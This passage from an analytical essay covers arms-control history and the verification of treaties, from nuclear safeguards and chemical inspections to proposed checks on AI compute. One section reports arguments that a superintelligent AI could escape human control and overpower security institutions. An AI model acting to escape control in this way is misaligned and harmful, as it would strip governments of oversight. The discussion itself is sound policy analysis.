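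Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for medium-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them itself. It and the Soviet Union agreed on narrower inspections in 1987.

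Coe and Vaynman say the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows the cases were important, but it doesn't show that fear of inspection caused most failures. It is easier to find documents in which officials worry about inspectors than to show that the same officials would otherwise have signed.

Some governments may not want mutual restraint. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), Trachtenberg argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States seeks stability while its rivals want to overturn the present order. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes states that negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or to make war less likely. He finds all three purposes in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and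 Vaynman would answer Trachtenberg that even a hostile state saves money if it can get the same result without an arms race, and that good enough monitoring removes the need for trust. The superpowers' agreements count against Trachtenberg's claim that meaningful agreements are impossible, although opposed aims probably do make them rarer.

### Can outsiders tell a weapon from a tool?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to assess which technologies make the conflict between detection and secrecy worst. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, because inspecting a widely used technology exposes more secrets unrelated to the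 agreement.

They scored 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

| Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely used? | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2: long-range rockets after 1970, early space technology | Agreements on both |
| Yes | Yes | 16, including warships, aircraft and tanks | Agreements, usually checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
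| No | No | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Three agreements with narrow scope or intrusive inspections, and three failures |
| No | Yes | 5: cyber tools, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology after 1953, space technology after 1970 | No agreements except a biological weapons ban without verification |

Some technologies became easier or harder to control over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open launch pads, and the superpowers agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better satellites. Space technology became harder to control once a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and three rounds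 of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 cases strongly support their theory. However, they scored the cases themselves, and states may lack an agreement for simpler reasons than the theory gives. For example, Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of an agreement to limit motor vehicles as strong support, although probably few governments ever wanted one.

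On both scales, the technologies most likely to empower individuals do badly:

| Technology | Distinguishing military from civilian use | How widely used | Outcome or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Hard, because medicine and weapons work can use the same microscopic agents | Little in armed forces, widely in the economy | Ban without verification |
| Drones | Hard since about 2006, as many military and civilian models look alike | Widely in both | Limits considered, none agreed |
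| Cyber tools | Hard, since code for testing a network can also attack it | Widely in both | Limits considered, none agreed |
| AI | Hard, because the code hides its purpose | Increasingly in both | Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail |

For technologies like these, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating conduct instead of possession. A government can see that someone has attacked a hospital's network without inspecting anyone's software. But it sees the violation only after the damage, which would be too late for a pathogen that spreads by itself.

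### High compliance can mean low ambition

Agreement alone does not show that a treaty changed anything. In "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may obey their treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had concluded that punishment matters little because states usually obey their treaties even without it.

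One measure of a treaty's depth is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If a state plans to build 90 missiles, it can comply with a limit of 100 without changing its plans. A limit of 20 would require it to build 70 fewer, which would give it a strong reason to cheat, so the treaty would need better detection and heavier penalties. High compliance with the first limit is therefore not evidence of how states would treat the second.

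Depth is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. A treaty that requires little change at first may also become useful later, if it restrains a new government that wants the weapon. Even so, the warning is a reason to ask what each party gave up before counting how many complied.

### The chemical and biological weapons bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Any army that suffered a gas attack would notice it, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Many governments kept their stocks and reserved the right to retaliate.

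The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and banned development, production and stockpiling. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them, so the United States gave up little by joining. The Soviet Union had far more to give up, and it secretly broke the convention, which fits the warning of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom.

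The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has both inspections and greater depth. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. But Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, so the treaty did not cause all of the destruction. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

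The two conventions expose a weakness in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. It gives chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, since both have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and both are used widely in the economy but little by armed forces. Yet it puts chemical technology in the group where inspections are possible and biotechnology in the group where Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail. Something other than the scores must explain the difference. It may be that an army needs tonnes of nerve agent but can grow a pathogen from a tiny sample, or that governments finished the chemical treaty just after the Cold War.

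### Autonomous weapons: the talks of November 2026

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs, have discussed them since 2014. All 128 members must agree to any decision. At their five-yearly review conference in 2021, they failed to agree after opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. A group of government experts then continued the work. Its mandate, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), again required consensus and allowed ten days of meetings a year.

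In September 2026 the experts agreed on a definition and some basic principles, according to Burkhalter's *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (2026). But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cuts. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, or whether a weapon's behaviour must be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

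In October the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. When the next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers.

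At UN talks on AI killer robots, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. After a week, the members agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). They left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026).

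Diplomats blamed Russia most, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays a Guardian report. They said the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks while the American delegation looked for a text everyone could accept. But the United States also opposed a binding treaty, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Some delegates thought the existing laws of war were enough. RBC-Ukraine lists China among the countries supporting or willing to support new rules, which is hard to reconcile with its abstention in October. A French researcher quoted in the Straits Times calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

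Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts that states will fail to agree on limits for autonomous weapons. Two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval, and an update could change that in minutes. But there is little sign that the difficulty of verification decided the outcome. Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* reports that Russia, the United States and Israel called the demands for limits premature and excessive. States that expect to do well with autonomous weapons may not prefer mutual restraint, in which case better inspections would not persuade them.

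A deal in 2028 could still require armies to change little. The convention's members last banned a type of weapon in 1995, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people. No army relied on such lasers, so obeying the ban was easy. If the 2028 text only requires armies to apply laws they already accept, they will probably comply with it too.

Supporters of stronger rules could negotiate in another forum that doesn't require consensus. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such a treaty can restrain its members and stigmatize a weapon, but the largest developers remain free to build it if they don't join. Members may also withdraw when they feel threatened, as several countries recently did from the landmine treaty.

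### Proposals to limit advanced AI

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not require members to apply it to national security, and it does not limit any AI capability. Several researchers and campaigners want an agreement that goes much further.

The most flexible proposals would let development continue under supervision. In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed that anyone training a model with more than a set amount of compute should have to pass audits. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Wagman's plan, in which agreed warning signs would trigger pauses, is similar.

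In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence, which he defines as AI vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Under his proposal, the United States would ban its development at home and then seek an agreement with other countries. Each member would prevent its development on its own territory, and together they would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders who tried to build it.

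A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move any cluster larger than about 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities. The training limit would have stopped DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The cluster limit is about a fiftieth of the threshold in the American chip rule of November 2026.

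Miotti's main argument is that nobody would win the race. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, lags far behind the systems' capabilities, so a government that built superintelligence could not control it. If governments believed this, the restraint game would change. Suppose secret building is still worth 5 if it goes well, but carries a chance *p* of a disaster worth −20 to everyone. Building then pays less than mutual restraint when:

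5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* < 3

This holds when *p* is above 8%. A government that accepts such a figure has no reason to cheat if its rival is holding back. But if it expects the rival to build anyway, and thinks a second project would add little danger, it may still join the race. A government that believes it can control the technology faces the original prisoner's dilemma. Agreement therefore depends largely on whether the US and Chinese governments come to share a view of the danger.

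Miotti also thinks governments could enforce a ban, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow and satellites can see large data centres. Under a ban on all training above a certain size, inspectors would not need to know whether a model was military or civilian, which avoids the first of Vaynman and Volpe's problems. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but they would have lost civilian vehicles too.

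Lost benefits are a serious objection to a ban. Miotti would prohibit only superintelligence, but nobody knows which training run would produce it, so a cautious treaty would set its limit well below the level thought to be dangerous and block useful systems as well. If the lost medicine, science and economic growth made mutual restraint worse than an arms race, neither government would want the treaty. Audits would sacrifice fewer of these benefits, but they rely on tests that can detect a dangerous model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that even a rule governments can check reliably may not address the danger it was written for.

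Critics also fear that a treaty would not stop the race. A state that held back alone could fall behind, and Baker and colleagues report that American and Chinese lawmakers seem to have retreated from stricter domestic rules for this reason. Companies might also rush to finish large training runs before a limit took effect. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, but much of the necessary technology does not exist yet. Miotti concedes that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Terrorists and other small groups might then be able to build what the treaty had forbidden.

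Great powers may refuse to limit AI. Miotti admits that the US government has little interest in international cooperation and that relations with China are tense, but he says people once raised the same objections to nuclear non-proliferation, and no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because deterrence may explain much of that record. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, whereas an AI ban would require the leading countries to stop first.

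In 2025 Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have since called for binding limits. But none of them governs the United States or China. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could change minds quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Inspection technology would still take time to develop, so governments that might one day want a treaty have reason to fund research on it now.

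## Can compliance be verified?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more practice than any other inspectorate at looking for secret violations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspection. The IAEA has therefore never had to determine whether a great power was keeping to a limit on its own weapons. An AI treaty would require this kind of check on great powers.

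### Accounting for nuclear material

A country begins by declaring all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors visit each plant to compare the building with the declared design. They then agree with the operator on areas within the plant where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves.

The operator keeps accounts for each area, and the government passes them to the IAEA. About once a year the operator also counts and measures everything on site. The difference between the books and the count is called material unaccounted for:

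*MUF* = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and closes with 517 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Someone may have stolen the 3 kg, it may be stuck in the pipes, or it may never have existed, since every measurement has some error.

Inspectors check the accounts independently. They count fuel assemblies, compare serial numbers, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't keep them out, and a camera over a storage pond records any cask that leaves.

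How often inspectors come depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA's traditional goal is to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, and a loss of low-enriched uranium within a year.

### The significant quantity

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material should worry them. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), or low-enriched uranium containing 75 kg of uranium-235.

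These figures are conventions, and critics have long said they are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's figures were several times too high for a state with modern weapon designs.

Large plants pose a different problem, because even a small percentage error in measurement can be a large amount of plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel. A standard error of 1% in its annual balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. For accounting to detect a theft 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the missing amount would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or roughly 260 kg, which is enough for more than 30 bombs. The IAEA responds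 by drawing up balances more often and relying more on cameras, seals and instruments inside the plant.

Honest operators can lose track of large amounts too. In 1994 the public learned that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside equipment at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Nobody had stolen it, but the operator needed until 1996 to clean out the equipment and account for most of it.

### The search for undeclared sites

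Accounting cannot detect nuclear material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly been working towards a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that the IAEA visited regularly, but in buildings that inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

A year later North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Chemical analysis of samples taken by inspectors suggested that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to examine two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored the waste, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Inspectors never found the missing plutonium, but they had found an inconsistency that the government could not explain, and its refusal to allow the inspection was also informative.

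These two cases led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which is in force in more than 140 countries. Under it, a country must declare more than before, including its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its factories for centrifuge parts and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors also have more access. They can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples elsewhere.

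Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories can find uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure how enriched they are. In 2003 Iran delayed inspectors' visit to a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, and refurbished it before they arrived, but samples taken there still contained traces of enriched uranium. Analysts in Vienna compare such results with satellite pictures, trade records and tips from governments, and look for anything that does not fit the country's declaration.

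The protocol is voluntary, and inspectors cannot force their way into a building, as their loss of access in Iran has shown. If a government refuses access, the IAEA can report the refusal to its board of governors, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

### Chemical plants and the inspection nobody requests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention has 193 members, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The OPCW cannot account for every kilogram of chemicals as the IAEA does for nuclear material, because too many useful chemicals are made worldwide. Instead, the convention sorts the dangerous ones into three lists. The strictest covers nerve agents, mustard gas and a few chemicals closely tied to making them. The loosest covers chemicals that industry uses in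 bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics.

Companies tell their government what they make, and the government declares the plants to the OPCW. Inspectors then make routine visits, with a day's notice at the most sensitive sites and five days' notice at the least sensitive. They compare production records with equipment and stocks, and may analyse samples. They can set their instruments to identify only chemicals relevant to the convention, which protects trade secrets about the company's other products. Before the pandemic, they visited about 240 industrial plants a year, out of roughly 5,000 open to inspection.

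The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The OPCW's executive council can block a request it considers frivolous, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, although it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter.

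No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that demands one may have to reveal its intelligence, will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and can expect a demand in return. Britain did not request one after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury and nearby Amesbury, although it accused Russia of carrying out the attack with Novichok, a type of nerve agent. Instead, it asked the OPCW to confirm which substance was used. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* repeats the accusation and says Russia also used Novichok against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020.

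Russia denies this. If the British account is right, Russia kept or made nerve agent after the OPCW confirmed in 2017 that the country's entire declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes had been destroyed. Inspections designed to find an army's supply are poor at finding the small amount needed to murder one person. They also depend on a country's initial declaration being honest. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration. According to the British statement, 42 more munitions were destroyed in August 2026 with the help of the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's.

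### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can call for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Members have promised to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many do not send them and nobody checks those that arrive. The convention's support unit in Geneva has four staff, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500.

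Under a separate mechanism, the UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, but not their possession. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked him to review the mechanism's procedures, which date from 1990, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A review could lead either to modern methods or to new ways of obstructing an investigation.

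The Soviet Union joined the biological convention as one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official texts, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that employed tens of thousands of people and officially made vaccines and medicines.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson confirmed it two years later by mapping where the victims had been. Most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

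The outside world learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme from insiders rather than inspections. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. His account helped Britain and the United States gain access to four sites in January 1991. The visitors left convinced that the Soviet Union was developing weapons, but their hosts denied it, and much of the equipment could also be explained by peaceful uses. Without Pasechnik's information, routine inspectors might have seen only a large vaccine industry. Further visits under a 1992 agreement tapered off within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories.

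Iraq shows that accounting can sometimes work in biology too. In 1995 UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals needed and could not say where it had gone. Iraq then admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. But the Security Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country, and no treaty would give inspectors the same powers over a country that joined voluntarily.

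### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add verification. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, the negotiating body, combined compulsory declarations with visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the nearly finished text in July 2001. It said the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets.

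Those objections reflect the trade-off between monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, although they sound contradictory. The United States also had secrets to protect. Six weeks later the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly run several biodefence projects, including one to build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials considered this legal because its purpose was defensive, but an inspector who found the device might have judged it a violation.

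Serious work on verification resumed only after the members set up a new working group in 2022. The group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text by word count (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The remaining text is the hardest to agree on. The agreement is also provisional, so any government may go back on it if the whole report fails.

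The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification measures, and Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. Export controls may be harder to settle. Some importing countries want a way to contest refusals, while exporters want to keep the final say. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) calls this issue deeply contested. The group has one session left before a review conference in 2027. UNODA lists that session for 7 to 11 December 2026. In August, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

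If adopted, the version of the text in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would set up another group, not an inspectorate. The new group would study compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations and a possible new agency, and would report to the review conference after next, in about 2032. The support unit would grow from four people to seven.

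### How many sites, how many visits?

Part of biology's difficulty is the number of places that inspectors would have to visit. Suppose a country declares *N* sites, *v* of them break the rules, and inspectors choose *n* sites at random. If every visit to a violating site reveals the breach, the chance of catching at least one violator is:

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *v*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every visit goes to a site that is complying. The table compares 50 large data centres with 10,000 biological laboratories, with five violators in each group. The last column assumes that a visit to a violator reveals the breach only half the time, rather than every time.

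| | Sites | Visits | Chance of catching at least one | If visits miss half of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 50 | 25 | 97.5% | about 77% |
| Laboratories | 10,000 | 200 | 9.6% | about 5% |

The laboratory inspectors make eight times as many visits but catch far less, because detection depends on the share of sites they visit. They would have to visit more than 5,200 laboratories to reach 97.5%.

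A government that cheats at only one site faces a 50% risk of detection if the site is a data centre and 2% if it is a laboratory. In the repeated arms race described earlier, even a patient government needed an annual detection risk of at least 11% to make restraint worthwhile, so random visits on this scale could deter cheating in data centres but not in laboratories.

Knowing where to look helps more than hiring more inspectors. If a tip or a pattern in trade records narrowed the 10,000 laboratories to 500 that included all five violators, the same 200 visits would catch at least one about 92% of the time. None of these calculations covers undeclared sites, because they aren't on the list from which inspections are drawn.

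### Counting chips and computing time

Large-scale AI is on the easier-to-verify side of the table, at least for now, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and few buildings hold that many. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker and colleagues have worked out in detail how governments might verify compliance with an AI agreement. Both divide the task as nuclear inspectors do, into checking whether declared computers are doing what their owners claim and looking for undeclared ones.

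Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin this immediately. They would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and the data centres may be hard to find.

A chip could also report its location. Servers at known places would send it a signal and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 km away. This reveals less than a visit does, but it is only as trustworthy as the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind for customers to install. A rival government would need much stronger assurance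 than commercial software that an owner chooses to run.

The opening inventory would be hard to get right, as it was in Syria. Inspectors who relied on sales records would miss smuggled chips. About 140,000 of these may have reached China in 2024 alone, enough for nearly 190 clusters of the minimum size covered by the American rule of November 2026. Inspectors would need to count chips made in China separately, at Chinese factories.

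Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are used for. In "compute accounting", a data centre keeps a register of its work, proves as much of the register as it can, and shows that the remaining computing time is too little for a violation. A centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm how 95% of those hours were used, 1.08 million remain unaccounted for.

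The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so the centre could not have secretly repeated it on similar chips. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations, and a run of that size would take about 0.93 million chip-hours at the same efficiency. The centre would have to prove almost 96% of its work to rule out a secret run at that limit.

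The unproven hours resemble a nuclear plant's "material unaccounted for" and pose the same difficulty at scale. Ten such centres would together have 10.8 million unproven chip-hours, enough to train nearly four V3s if the centres could work together. Scher and Thiergart therefore count distributed training, in which separate sites train one model, among the main obstacles, and think that inspectors may need to monitor fairly small centres too. Computing time is also harder to audit afterwards, because past calculations leave only the records that someone kept, whereas a plant operator can clean out a pipe and weigh the missing plutonium two years later.

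### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence for confirming what a data centre's chips did. They think that each could reveal violations by itself if governments developed it fully, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A protected record of the programs and models each chip ran | Simple versions exist; secure ones need research and perhaps new chips |
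| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Research and new devices needed |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether total activity matches the declared total | Research needed, along with trusted computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about hidden or falsified work | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon |
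| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Already in use |

The hardware layers have to satisfy two governments that distrust each other. The inspected country fears that a device will be used to steal its models, while the other government fears that the device will report false information. Both would therefore have to examine the device's design and manufacture. Inspectors could test declarations by rerunning a sample of the declared work on a separate set of computers, which both sides would have to trust not to leak the code and data.

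Scher and Thiergart also suggest a simpler physical restriction. A data centre could arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Operators could still use the chips to answer users' questions, which takes little network traffic, but could not efficiently combine the groups for a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but would not need to see the code.

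Some agreements would limit what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it. Inspectors would then have to test the model and confirm that it was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as still in its early stages. Protected areas inside some current chips can run a program that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's secrets, but these areas may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

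If each of the six layers missed a violation 30% of the time, and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. The three that depend on people, which are the closest to ready, would all miss it 2.7% of the time. But a government determined to cheat would weaken all three at once by choosing loyal staff, coaching them for interviews and watching for foreign spies, so the true figure would be higher than 2.7%. Pasechnik's defection shows that secrecy can fail even in a police state, but the programme he exposed had by then run for about 15 years.

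Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can do harm. Devices that monitor every large computer could help a government spy on its citizens or companies, and if the devices could also switch chips off, whoever controlled them would have enormous power. Baker and colleagues propose limiting checks to the largest projects and requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Costs and lead times

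Inspectors would probably be a small part of the cost of verification. The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards is roughly €150 million a year, about a twentieth of the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. Replacing insecure chips, building trusted computers for the checks and interrupting commercial work would cost much more. Some of the necessary devices do not exist yet, so nobody can estimate their cost.

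Lead times are somewhat clearer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers would need less than two years to design and test one version of a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside existing chips and monitor them. Governments would then have to manufacture and install it. Most of the other technical methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart still think governments could verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because inspectors with enough access could do much of the work of the missing technology.

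That conclusion assumes that governments are strongly committed. Guards, cameras and foreign inspectors in every data centre are the kind of access states have refused in the past, so better devices matter mainly because they could collect the same evidence less intrusively. Both studies also propose designs rather than report trials. Baker and colleagues drew on published work and 18 interviews with experts, and call for pilot projects and teams that try to defeat the devices. No two rival governments are known to have run such a trial on each other's data centres.

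Administrative tools have developed faster. The American chip rule of November 2026 gives suppliers a reason to find out who uses large clusters abroad, which is the beginning of a register. But this information identifies customers without showing what they train. The rule also serves American export policy, so China has no reason to accept the information as evidence about American companies.

### Would better algorithms defeat a compute rule?

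The IAEA can keep the same significant quantity for decades because physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb. Computing has no such fixed minimum, since researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

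Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴. Efficiency would have to improve a hundredfold before anyone could reach that ability within the limit, which takes between six and seven halvings:

*t* = 8 × log₂(100) ≈ 53 months

The treaty would remain effective for about four and a half years, or from under three to almost eight across Epoch AI's range. Its members could lower the limit as methods improved, but each cut would bring more and smaller sites under inspection, so inspecting the 50 data centres in the example would gradually become more like inspecting the 10,000 laboratories.

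Specialised models may need a lower limit from the start. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. The institute's draft treaty would have forbidden V3's training run, but anyone can download the finished model and run it on one server with eight H200 chips, too few for the treaty to monitor. Counting chips would still limit how many copies someone could run at once. That matters for a cyber campaign that needs thousands of agents working together, but it would do little against one person who wants advice on a pathogen.

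A compute rule could therefore delay the most advanced models and give governments advance warning of them, but it would protect less each year and would not cover models already published. To prevent misuse by individuals, inspectors would have to get access to a model before its release, test it, and then keep its weights inside a guarded data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding the weights as a way to monitor how people use a model, but this works only if every developer of comparable models does the same.

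## How can states be made to police individuals at home?

Treaties bind only governments, so the law and police of each country have to stop people there from making nerve agents or writing malware. In March 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier but had not ratified it, and making sarin was not in itself a crime there. Parliament banned sarin production a month after the attack.

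The usual approach is to oblige every government to outlaw the dangerous conduct, control the materials and prosecute offenders. The chemical and biological weapons conventions impose such duties, but only on their members. In 2004 the UN Security Council tried to extend these duties to all states.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* less than three months after Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology. The resolution forbids states to support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making, acquiring, moving or using these weapons. States must set up domestic controls to account for and guard dangerous materials, and to police borders and exports.

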